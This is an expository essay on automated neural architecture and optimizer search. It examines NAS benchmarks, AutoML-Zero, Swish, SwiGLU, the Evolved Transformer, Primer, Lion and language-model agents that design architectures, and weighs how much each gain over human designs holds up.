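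Since the searched and random designs come from the same space and are trained the same way, any difference between them must come from the search strategy. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched designs were worse on average than the random ones. The differences ranged from −3.4 percent, for ENAS on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes), to +2.9 percent. Only PDARTS beat the random designs on all five datasets.

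The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 under recipes ranging from a plain baseline to a full set of common tricks, including Cutout, more than twice as many passes through the data, and more filters per layer. The fullest recipe added over three percentage points to accuracy, while the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random designs reached 98.15 percent, a quarter of a point below the record. One of the tricks, AutoAugment, came from an automated search over ways of altering the training pictures, so people can't take all the credit for the gain from training.

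Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Accuracy ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 percent, with an average of 97.03, which left little room for a search strategy to do better than random selection. When they replaced the available operations with a deliberately inefficient set, accuracy shifted by only 0.18 percentage points. The arrangement of cells, which people had fixed in advance, mattered more than the operations the program chose between.

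Yang and colleagues found that changing the number of cells in a network changed how designs ranked, but most of the change was probably noise among designs too similar to rank. The finding is therefore probably only weak evidence against the third premise, that what wins in proxy runs wins at full size. Searches in this space usually test networks of 8 cells and then build a final network of 20. When the number of cells changed, some designs moved by as many as 18 places in a ranking of 32, and the rank correlation between the two depths was 0.54. The correlation was even lower, at 0.48, when networks of the same depth were trained with two different random seeds.

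### Tables of trained networks

Repeating a search hundreds of times would show how much of its result is luck, but training that many networks takes too much compute. For *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) therefore trained all 423,624 designs in their search space in advance. They trained each design on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through the data, which took over 100 years of TPU time. They published the results as a table, so a search program can look up a design's accuracy in milliseconds. Researchers can then compare programs on the same space and training recipe, and run each one 500 times with almost no compute.

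With 500 runs per method, some strategies clearly beat random search. The best three were the AmoebaNet team's form of evolution, which discards the oldest design, and two programs, SMAC and BOHB, that use a statistical model of past results to pick promising designs to try next. They moved ahead of random search after about 25 designs, reached its final accuracy about five times sooner, and kept improving. Reinforcement learning overtook random search at about the same point but then improved much more slowly. TPE, another model-based program, did no better than random search.

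The table also shows why evolution works. Designs that differ by a few changes tend to have similar accuracy, and about a third of the space lies within six changes of one of the top designs, so small steps from a good design often lead to a better one. Random search cannot use this pattern, and each draw has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of landing in the top group. But the best cell was only modestly better than a cell modelled on the hand-designed ResNet, averaging 94.32 percent accuracy against 93.12 percent, and most designs in the space scored above 90 percent.

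Ying and colleagues could not test weight-sharing programs directly on the table, but Yu and colleagues ran three of them in the same space and used the table to rank the designs they found. The best design from ten runs of ENAS ranked 96,939th. A random design has a 77 percent chance of ranking lower than that, so the chance that ten random designs all rank lower is 0.77¹⁰, or 7 percent. The same calculation gave 24 percent for DARTS and 62 percent for NAO. When Yu and colleagues let ENAS and NAO learn from the true accuracies in the table instead of from shared weights, the figures rose to 90 and 92 percent. The search strategies could therefore learn, but the scores from shared weights had been misleading. These higher figures make the modified versions look better than they are, however, because ten random designs are a weak comparison for a program that can consult the table freely.

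A follow-up, *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), has a smaller table of 15,625 cells, with results on several datasets. Nearly every kind of search program can use its search space.

### Larger spaces and reused ones

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) defended weight sharing in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* The team was mostly from Google and included Le and Hanxiao Liu, the lead author of DARTS. They argued that the negative results came from small datasets and narrow search spaces, and that a bad result may only mean that a method is hard to tune. They ran TuNAS, an improved weight-sharing search, on ImageNet in three search spaces of increasing size, and required every network to process an image within a fixed time. One search took about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs. The table gives accuracy on validation images.

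| Designs in the space | TuNAS | Best of 20 random | Best of 250 random | Best known network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.2% |
| 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

The search beat random search in all three spaces, even when random search had ten times its budget, and its lead was greater in larger spaces. Between the first two spaces, which had the same time limit, the lead grew almost entirely because the random designs got worse. In the smaller space, people had set the filter sizes to resemble those from an earlier search that used more compute, while in the larger one the program chose them. The search strategy made up for the knowledge that people had removed from the space. But it only matched known networks, and all three spaces were built around the MobileNets, a family of networks Google designed for phones.

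Recent assessments of random search are mixed. In *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Network Similarity Directed Initialization* (2025), a study of medical tissue images, evolutionary search consistently beat random search when each had 16 GPU-hours, provided the evolutionary search started from a deliberately varied population. A survey, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), still calls random search a strong baseline that often matches or beats structured methods on a fixed budget. According to the survey, this is because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices, and random sampling tries many values of each.

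Defenders can also reply that a good search space is worth the effort because people design it only once. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested were variants of DARTS, and Bender and colleagues used the same search algorithm for recognising images and for locating objects in them. Reuse works less well on data that is less like photographs. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) list published results on ten varied tasks, including heart recordings and fluid flow, in which a later version of DARTS did worse than an expert's design on seven. They say that people must rebuild a conventional search space for each new task.

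### AutoML-Zero: starting from arithmetic

A bolder response was to remove the human knowledge from the search space. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used a program to evolve the whole learning algorithm, including the model, the way it learns and its starting values. The program combined 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

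Each candidate is a short program with three parts. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict receives an example and outputs a number as its answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and may change anything in memory. After training, the system runs Predict alone on new examples and records the accuracy. Evolution starts from empty programs and works as it did for AmoebaNet, except that a random change adds or deletes an instruction, alters an instruction's argument, or rewrites a whole part.

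Good programs are rare in this space. Real and colleagues made the problem easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each part of the program. Even then, only about one random program in 10⁷ did as well as the standard method on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to data. For the hardest of these simple tasks, the figure was about one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. When the data no longer followed a straight line, random search found no good programs.

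Evolution did find working programs there. Real and colleagues labelled random data with a small two-layer "teacher" network and again allowed only the operations that such a network needs. With one teacher to imitate, evolution wrote that teacher's weights into the program as constants. With a hundred different teachers, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of passing the error backwards through the layers to work out how to change each weight.

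The main experiments lifted these restrictions. Each task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, with each picture compressed to at most 256 numbers. Because the tasks were small, one processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, the ten thousand processes in an experiment would test about 10¹³ programs in five days, nearly a billion times as many candidates as Zoph and Le trained. In 13 of 20 experiments, the search produced a program that beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. On full-size pictures, the best evolved program scored 84.06 percent, against 82.22 percent for the two-layer network, which was tuned with the same total compute.

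The winning program added noise to its input, multiplied inputs together, scaled every weight correction to the same length and combined the weights from all stages of training. Researchers already knew versions of all four techniques. The evolutionary search also produced different techniques under different training conditions. When Real and colleagues started from the two-layer network and cut training to ten passes, a learning rate that shrinks over time appeared in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 with a hundred passes. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights, which the researchers could not explain.

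The evolved program was far less accurate than the best methods of the day. It got 16 percent of pictures wrong when choosing between two classes, while the networks from the cell searches got about 3 percent wrong when choosing among ten. Running the search longer would not have closed the gap, because the search space had no practical way to express convolution or batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the numbers inside a network using a whole batch of examples. Programs handled one example at a time and had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. People had chosen these limits too, and they spent a good deal of time working out what the evolved code did before they could tune it for new tasks.

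### The cost of leaving knowledge out

The first premise is that people can write the design choices that matter as a search space. They can do this for variations on a kind of network that already works, but then the design of the space supplies much of the accuracy, and a good search strategy adds perhaps a percentage point or two. AutoML-Zero built much less human design into its space and needed an enormous number of trials to reach techniques that researchers already had. TuNAS falls between these cases, since it recovered one set of hand-tuned choices with the compute needed to train a few dozen networks.

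The premise therefore holds where researchers already know roughly what a good design looks like, and search can take over much of the tuning there. It is unproven for new kinds of design, because a space wide enough to contain them has so far been too sparse in good designs to search at a useful scale. Solving this would require a source of candidates that can produce almost any program but mostly produces ones that work, which is the main reason to try language models.

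## Searches that found parts for language models

An older way to search a space in which most programs fail is to start from a program that already works. Google researchers did this three times between 2019 and 2023, twice with the architecture behind today's language models and once with the optimizer used to train them. In 2017, Google researchers also searched for a new activation function, which is small enough to build from scratch. Each of the four searches produced something that beat the standard human design, at least in the researchers' own experiments. It is harder to tell whether these advantages hold at scale, because the largest language models are now thousands of times bigger than any network trained in these searches.

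A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that a Google team published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two halves. The first half, attention, gives each token information from other tokens. The second half, the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a grid of weights to get a longer list, passes each number through an activation function, and multiplies by a second grid to restore the original length. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, as its activation function.

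### Swish

By 2017, people had proposed many replacements for ReLU, but their gains varied from one network to the next and most practitioners stayed with ReLU. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used a program to search for a better one.

The program built candidates from a "core unit", which takes two inputs, applies a one-input function to each, and combines the results with a two-input function. There were 25 one-input functions, such as x², sin(x) and max(x, 0), and ten two-input functions, such as a + b and max(a, b). With all of them available, a single core unit allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 candidates, few enough to try every one. Several units chained together allow about 10¹² candidates. To search those larger spaces, the program used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as in Zoph and Le's first search. It scored each candidate by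 replacing ReLU with it in a small ResNet and training the network briefly on CIFAR-10.

Simple functions outperformed complicated ones, and the best used only one or two core units. Ramachandran and colleagues then tried eight of the top new functions in three larger networks, and six still performed well. The worst reached 85.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a network where ReLU reached 93.8 percent, so a good score in the small network did not guarantee a good score in a larger one, even on the same images.

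They called the best function Swish:

swish(x) = x · σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The number β is either fixed or trained along with the weights. With β = 1, Swish is a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip below zero:

| Input | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Swish | −0.03 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 4.97 |

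A larger β brings the curve closer to ReLU, while β = 0 gives the straight line x/2.

On ImageNet, Swish raised the accuracy of the phone-sized NASNet-A by 0.9 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and by 1.4 points according to its results section. Judging by the individual runs, the smaller figure appears to be for β fixed at 1 and the larger for a trained β. The gain was 2.2 points on MobileNet (also a small network), about half a point on the much larger Inception-ResNet-v2, and 0.1 on Inception-v4. For comparison, Ramachandran and colleagues note that a year of work on the Inception family had brought 1.3 points. Swish takes one line of code, and it beat ReLU on all nine models they tested, even though those models had been designed around ReLU.

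Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had proposed Swish with β = 1 earlier in 2017, for networks that learn to play games. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, credits them with it but calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search. GELU, a human design from 2016, has nearly the same shape. The search space also made Swish easy to find. One of its ten two-input functions was σ(a) · b, which gives Swish when both inputs are x. The people who wrote that list had already supplied the idea of multiplying a number by a sigmoid, and the search showed that the simplest use of it worked well.

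### The gate around Swish

Language models mostly use Swish inside a larger unit that a person designed. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, proposed several feed-forward blocks with a gate, including one called SwiGLU. An ordinary block computes one long list of numbers and applies the activation function to it. SwiGLU computes two lists from the same token, using separate weights W and V, applies Swish to one and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

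SwiGLU(x) = swish(Wx) ⊙ Vx

Suppose an entry of Vx is 3. If the matching entry of Wx is 2, Swish turns it into 1.76 and the product is 5.3. If the matching entry is −5, Swish turns it into −0.03 and the product is only −0.1. The entries of Wx thus control how much of Vx passes through.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the gate and the activation function each contribute. The team, mostly from Google and including Shazeer, put more than 40 published modifications into one codebase and trained each on the same web text with the same settings. Most of the models had about 223 million parameters, and the gated blocks had no more parameters than the ordinary ones. The table gives the final error on held-out text (lower is better).

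| Feed-forward block | Final loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.847 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.798 |
| Gate with ReLU | 1.803 |
| Gate with GELU | 1.792 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 |

Without a gate, Swish did slightly worse than ReLU. A gate with no activation function gave 0.040 of SwiGLU's 0.049 improvement. Inside the gate, Swish and GELU differed by 0.003, no more than repeated runs of one model usually differ early in training. Most of SwiGLU's advantage therefore comes from the gate, and a hand-designed function would have done about as well inside it.

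SwiGLU is nevertheless very widely used. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, treats it as part of the standard design shared by the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families of language models. Swish is a great success for automated search when measured by the number of models that contain it, but those models would be only slightly worse without the search.

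### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched for a better version of the whole transformer layer. At the time, transformers were used mainly for translation. One stack of layers, the encoder, read the original sentence, and another, the decoder, wrote the translation. The search space was modeled on NASNet's, with one cell for each stack. It was just large enough to represent the original transformer exactly, and it contained about 10¹¹⁵ designs.

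The first population consisted of copies of the transformer. In smaller trial searches that began this way, the best networks averaged a perplexity of 4.50 on the translation task. When the searches began with random designs instead, the best networks averaged 5.23, which was worse than the transformer's own 4.75.

The other difficulty was scoring the candidates. Training one properly took ten hours on a TPU chip. So and colleagues tried smaller datasets and very short training runs, but found no proxy that predicted well how a design would do on the full task. They therefore gave longer training only to candidates that scored well early on. Every candidate first trained for 60,000 steps. After 5,000 candidates, the program set a hurdle at the average score of the current population, and any later candidate that cleared it trained for 60,000 more steps. After another 5,000 candidates, the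 program added a second hurdle, and candidates that cleared it trained for a further 120,000 steps.

More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never got past the first stage. The search used 979 million training steps, compared with the 3.6 billion it would have used if every candidate had trained to the last stage. The 979 million steps still equal about 3,300 full training runs, and researchers later disagreed about how much energy the search had used.

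The winner added wide convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours, at the bottom of both the encoder and the decoder. It also used a gated unit in the encoder and Swish in the decoder, both of which were already published and included in the search space. The upper part of each cell remained almost identical to the original transformer. In *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*, a post announcing the code's release, So (2019) pointed out that the same branching pattern of convolutions had appeared separately in the encoder and the decoder, and took this as a sign of a good design.

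The gains on English–German translation shrank as the models grew:

| Parameters | Transformer (BLEU) | Evolved Transformer (BLEU) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 61–64 million | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 210–222 million | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

In the first version of the paper, So and colleagues reported that the Evolved Transformer, at the largest size, needed half the arithmetic operations for the same quality. In the final version, they reported that it matched the big transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters. With more layers and further tuning, it set a record of 29.8 BLEU, against 29.7 for the best human design. They suspected that the large models were memorising their training data, which would hide an advantage. If so, the shrinking gain may be due more to the small translation dataset than to the architecture.

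The Evolved Transformer did less well when Narang and colleagues tested it. In their codebase, it finished with a loss of 1.863, worse than the ordinary transformer's 1.838. It needed 11 percent fewer arithmetic operations but completed 12 percent fewer training steps per second. The same mismatch between operation count and actual speed later hurt EfficientNet. The Evolved Transformer and the ordinary transformer performed equally well on English–German translation, the task used to evolve the new design. The Evolved Transformer did better on a set of language-understanding tests and much worse at summarising news articles.

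Human designs did little better. Most of the modifications in the study failed to help. The ones that helped were small changes (such as a new activation function or simpler normalisation), used more parameters or computation, or came from the same codebase that the study used. To test whether a modification might need its own training settings, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, but it still fell short of the original Transformer. They also argued that a really useful change should not depend on careful tuning. They asked twelve groups of inventors to check the code for their own modifications, and the six that replied found no mistakes.

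A search measures a design in one codebase and on one task, so it can easily select details that help only there. The Evolved Transformer changed many things at once, which made any such details harder to spot.

### Primer

Primer (So et al., 2021) searched at a lower level, over the code that defines one transformer layer. Its programs were built from individual operations such as adding, taking a logarithm or multiplying by a grid of weights. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. The search space was so large that most of it was useless. Among random programs as long as the transformer's, 78 percent could not train for more than five minutes before they became numerically unstable. The search again started from the transformer, split into subprograms for familiar pieces such as attention, ReLU and normalisation, which evolution could then alter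 or rearrange.

Each candidate was a small language model with about 35 million parameters. The program scored it by its perplexity after a fixed amount of training time on a chip, rather than a fixed number of training steps. A change that makes each step twice as slow can still improve the score if the model learns three times as much per step, but saving operations without saving time does not help.

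The search aimed to find models that perform well after a full day of training, but it trained each candidate for at most seven hours because a transformer reaches 90 percent of its final quality by then. Performance checks during training removed weak candidates early, which cut the average to 1.1 hours per candidate. The search tried about 25,000 candidates, then retrained the best 100 to pick a winner.

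The winning program differed from the transformer in many ways. To find out which changes mattered, So and colleagues tested each one in two codebases, either by removing it from the program or by adding it to an ordinary transformer. Some changes, such as multiplying a list of numbers by −1.12, had no effect. Sharing weights between two parts of attention usually made the model worse. A much wider feed-forward block helped greatly at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so they dropped it.

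Two changes helped reliably. The first was to square the output of ReLU, so that inputs of −1, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 9. Squared ReLU is close to a gated unit, which multiplies one number by another, but it multiplies a number by itself and needs no extra weights. The second was to add a short convolution to attention. Attention compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to set how much of each token's value, the information it passes on, to use. Primer's convolution blends each token's query with the queries of the two tokens before it, and does the same for keys and values.

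So and colleagues reported how much less compute Primer needed to reach the same quality as other transformers:

| Parameters | Compared with | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | original transformer | at least 1.7× |
| 110 million | original transformer | at least 1.8× |
| 537 million | T5, an earlier Google model | 4.2× |
| 537 million | T5 with SwiGLU and newer normalisation | 2× |
| 1.9 billion | transformer with GELU, similar to a small GPT-3 | 3× |

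Most of the factor of 4.2 comes from improvements that predate Primer, all made by people except the Swish in SwiGLU. The original T5 needed 15,700 chip-hours to reach its final perplexity. To reach the same perplexity, the version with SwiGLU and newer normalisation needed 4,600 and Primer needed 3,800. The earlier improvements therefore account for a factor of 3.4, and Primer adds only 1.2. Primer's lead over the improved T5 rises to a factor of 2 when the target is the lower perplexity that the improved T5 reaches after a full-length run.

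The factor grows in this way because a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly as it trains. The longer the baseline trains, the more compute it uses for its last small gains, and the more compute a slightly better model seems to save. As So and colleagues warn, anyone could inflate such a figure by training the baseline for too long. They copied T5's published training schedule to avoid choosing the length themselves.

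A fairer comparison lets each architecture use the best model size for its budget. In experiments with 23 to 385 million parameters, the loss *l* of the ordinary transformer fell with training compute *c* roughly as

l = a · c^(−k)

where *a* and *k* are constants fitted to the results. Primer followed a parallel curve, l = a · (bc)^(−k), so it needed only 1/b of the compute at every level of quality. The fraction saved stays the same as budgets grow, while the number of chip-hours saved grows in proportion. If the pattern continued to the largest models, one search would repay its cost many times over. The biggest test, however, had 1.9 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GPT-3's size. In that test Primer, with a third of the compute, beat the transformer on 5 of 27 language tasks, lost on one and matched it on the others.

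### Squared ReLU in 2026

Zhao and colleagues repeated the study by Narang's group with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a standard design that uses SwiGLU, along with 19 modified versions of that design, all at 1.2 billion parameters and on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They scored each model by its average accuracy on twelve benchmarks and trained the standard design three times to see how much the score varies by chance.

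Squared ReLU averaged 48.8 percent, against 48.3 for SwiGLU. That gap is 2.4 times the standard deviation between repeated runs, which would be fairly convincing for a single test. But with 19 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent, and the result was no longer significant after a correction for this. At 3 billion parameters, squared ReLU was ahead by 0.9 points, based on one run of each design. It is probably at least as good as SwiGLU at these sizes, but this is far from halving the compute needed for training. Zhao and colleagues did not test Primer's short convolution. Nvidia uses squared ReLU in its Nemotron language models, so this part of Primer has reached large models too, though SwiGLU remains the usual choice.

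The study also suggests that small proxy runs are better for removing bad designs than for choosing among good ones. All seven of the promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the standard design, but their order changed, and the one that had ranked first among all the designs at the smaller size came sixth. Another, one of only two clear improvements at 1.2 billion parameters, failed to train at 3 billion in all three attempts. With so few runs, the new order may be mostly noise, but a search that took only the top scorer from the smaller runs could have picked a design that failed to train at the next size.

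The automatic score can also fail. One modification replaced attention's softmax, which makes a token's weights on other tokens add up to 1, with separate sigmoids. Loss on held-out text was only 2.4 percent worse than the standard design's, but the benchmark average fell from 48 to 32 percent. The Evolved Transformer and Primer searches both ranked candidates by perplexity, which is calculated from that loss, so they would have scored this change as only slightly worse. Most changes did not produce this mismatch, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly in changes to the output of attention. A program that can rewrite attention freely would need a score that measures more than loss.

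### Lion

An optimizer is a good target for search because it is a short program that runs at every step of training. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, took up the approach of AutoML-Zero but looked only for this one part, and aimed to beat the best optimizers in use. The usual choice was AdamW, a form of the human-designed optimizer Adam. For each weight *w*, with gradient *g* (the slope of the error with respect to that weight), AdamW does roughly the following:

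m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here *m* is a running average of recent gradients, and *v* is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v makes steps smaller for weights whose gradients fluctuate a lot. The learning rate is η, and λ sets the strength of a slight pull towards zero that keeps the weights from growing too large.

The search covered programs built from 45 common mathematical functions. Each program received the weight, the gradient and the learning rate, and could store two numbers per weight between steps, as AdamW does. A random change could insert a line, delete one, or alter a function's input. Chen and colleagues first tried more than two million random programs, but the best was clearly worse than AdamW. They therefore filled the starting population with copies of AdamW. Evolving programs from those copies beat a search that only adjusted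 AdamW's constants, even when that search had four times as much compute, so the gain came from changing the form of the update rule.

Many new programs did the same thing as earlier ones but were written differently. Before running a program, the system worked out how the program's output depended on its inputs and checked whether it had already scored an equivalent one. This removed about 89 percent of the evaluations. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Each of those evaluations took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole project took about 3,000 chip-days.

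The real tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than these proxy runs, and the programs often adapted to the proxy. In many searches, the score on small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had begun to fall. In half of 50 searches, this started early. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the promising programs on progressively larger tasks. Only those that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger went on to one a hundred times larger, and so on. This is a workable solution, but it takes extra compute and someone has to choose the larger tasks.

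Automatic removal of lines that had no effect left some odd steps in the winning program. It limited the size of the gradient, took its arcsine, and computed a hyperbolic cosine. People removed all three operations because the next step overwrote the hyperbolic cosine and the other two made no difference to quality. They also noticed that the program divided *m* by √(m²), which is just the sign of *m* (+1 or −1).

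The last simplification took some algebra. The program kept two running averages in an awkward way, with constants close to 0.9 and 1.1:

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.1g + 1.1m

Putting the first line into the second gives

new v = −0.1g + 0.11g + 0.99v = 0.01g + 0.99v

so *v* is an ordinary running average with a long memory, and *m* is a temporary mixture of it with the latest gradient. Chen and colleagues renamed the stored average *m* and wrote the result as a new optimizer, Lion:

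u ← sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

w ← w − η(u + λw)

Suppose a weight's gradients alternate between +3 and −1. Their average is 1 and their average square is 5, so AdamW moves the weight by about 1/√5, or 0.45 times the learning rate, at each step. In Lion, the mixture is 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 after a gradient of +3 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after a gradient of −1. Both are positive, so Lion moves the weight by the full learning rate each time. Because its steps are larger, Lion needs a smaller learning rate, typically three to ten times smaller. Lion also stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two, which in one example reduced the number of chips needed from 16 to 8.

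Human-designed optimizers had used the sign before, notably signSGD in 2018. The search added the use of two different averages, one to choose the step and another to track past gradients. When Chen and colleagues used a single average for both, an image network scored 78.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 78.9 for AdamW and 79.5 for Lion. Two optimizers from an earlier Google search, PowerSign and AddSign, reached 77.4 percent.

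Lion's gains were largest on vision transformers. One vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.5 to 77.4 percent. The gain fell to about 0.7 points when the training images were altered more heavily, and it was only 0.1 points on ResNet-50. With a very large set of training images, Lion matched AdamW's accuracy using up to five times less compute. An image generator trained with Lion needed 2.3 times fewer steps.

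Lion's speed advantage in training language models depended on the data. On two modest collections, Wikipedia articles and old books, Lion trained medium-sized models 1.5 to 1.6 times faster than AdamW, and it trained a larger model on the books twice as fast. Chen and colleagues then trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, comparing Lion with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The two optimizers produced the same perplexity throughout training. The largest Lion model averaged 61.7 percent on 21 tests of language understanding, against 61.3 percent for Adafactor, but Chen and colleagues considered perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that optimizers differ less on large, high-quality datasets. Companies train their best language models on such datasets, so Lion's speed advantage was smallest where it would have been most useful.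 Its lower memory use does not depend on the data, and Google used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

### Later optimizer searches

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at steps based on the sign of the gradient, here combined with Adam's division by √v. Its moving averages give more weight to recent gradients than Adam's do, with constants of 0.855 and 0.936 instead of the usual 0.9 and 0.999. The paper presents the use of the sign as independent support for Lion, but that support is limited because the idea was already well known. The search also judged candidates by runs of only 500 steps, and the paper acknowledges that the lower constants may suit short runs and need testing in longer ones. This is a serious doubt because overfitting occurred even in Lion's search, which used much more compute.

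The other obstacle is the amount of computation these searches need. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares methods for automatically discovering learning algorithms, but excludes this kind of program search from its experiments as too inefficient. It notes that a single search for Lion took about 30,000 evaluations, even though the search started from hand-written optimizers. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation also requires a compute-intensive simulation, and a GPU cannot easily run thousands of different programs in parallel.

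AdamW is still the usual optimizer in experiments with language models, and Zhao and colleagues used it for every model in their 2026 study. Muon, its best-known recent alternative, was designed by people.

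## Language-model agents that design architectures

The evolutionary searches behind Primer and Lion altered programs at random, so they wasted many trials on changes that had no effect or made the program worse. A language model can propose better changes because it has trained on papers and code, and its rewrites of a network tend to resemble designs that work. It can also write any program, so people no longer have to list the permitted operations in advance.

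Language models still write a lot of broken networks. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, built a system called Genesys that designs new layers for language models. When they asked a language model to write a complete layer at once, only about 6 percent of the results passed their checks. Genesys raised this to 92 percent by having the model write one piece at a time. After each piece, a program tests whether the code runs, whether training can adjust all the weights, and whether the layer uses later tokens, which would let a network copy the words it is supposed to predict. Genesys keeps a piece that passes and has the model rewrite one that fails.

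Suppose a layer has ten pieces and the model gets each one right three times out of four. It gets all ten right in a single attempt only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), so it needs about 18 attempts, or 180 pieces, to produce a working layer. If the system keeps every correct piece and retries only the wrong ones, it needs about 13 pieces (10/0.75).

Cheng and colleagues also measured how much Genesys benefits from reading papers. Over the first 300 designs, the average benchmark score of its population rose by 4.1 points. Without access to a library of 297 papers it rose by 3.4 points, and without the results of test runs to guide selection it rose by only 2.2. Looking up papers therefore helped less than running experiments, although the language model's training had already covered much of the literature.

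### AIRA-Compose

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe two systems and test agents' designs at larger sizes. In AIRA-Design, agents write the code for new kinds of attention. In AIRA-Compose, agents only choose the order of ready-made layers, so the search space is still fixed and the language model replaces only the search strategy.

AIRA-Compose offers three kinds of layer: attention, a feed-forward block and Mamba. Mamba, which humans designed, reads tokens in order and carries a fixed-size memory forward. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation Mamba needs but quadruples the computation attention needs. *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss And Beat A Human-Tuned Training* (2026), an AI-generated podcast episode about the paper, describes how the search works. Each design has sixteen layers, which allows 3¹⁶, or about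 43 million, possible orders, or 65,536 without Mamba. The agent proposes an order, a program trains a tiny network with that order, and the agent sees the network's error on held-out text before proposing another.

Eleven agents, running on language models such as GPT-5 and o3-mini, each had 24 hours to search and repeated the search ten times. Together they tried about 2,300 different layer orders in candidate networks with at most a few million parameters. Code written by the researchers then grouped the best designs, picked out the dominant pattern and repeated it to make deeper networks of 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures in two families: AIRAformers, which are transformers, and AIRAhybrids, which also contain Mamba layers.

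The main comparison is with Llama 3.2, Meta's own family of small language models. According to the podcast, every architecture in the comparison was trained on the same 37.5 billion tokens, so it tests Llama's architecture rather than the released model, which was trained on far more text. At 1 billion parameters, AIRAformer-D's accuracy on standard benchmarks was 2.4 percent higher than Llama's, and AIRAhybrid-D's was 3.8 percent higher. The hybrid's loss was about 2.72, compared with 2.82 for Llama, so its perplexity was about 10 percent lower. The hybrid's larger accuracy gain is less certain because, according to the podcast, the comparison that includes Mamba used one training run per design, while the one without Mamba used three.

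Other methods have produced gains of similar size without agents. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) used more than 200 training runs, with models from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, to fit a formula that predicts how a transformer's proportions affect its loss. Models with proportions chosen using the formula had up to 2.1 percent higher accuracy than Llama 3.2 for the same training budget and generated text 42 percent faster. The two studies used different data, so the small difference between 2.1 and 2.4 percent doesn't show which method is better. But a program could evidently improve on Llama 3.2's design without reasoning about architecture.

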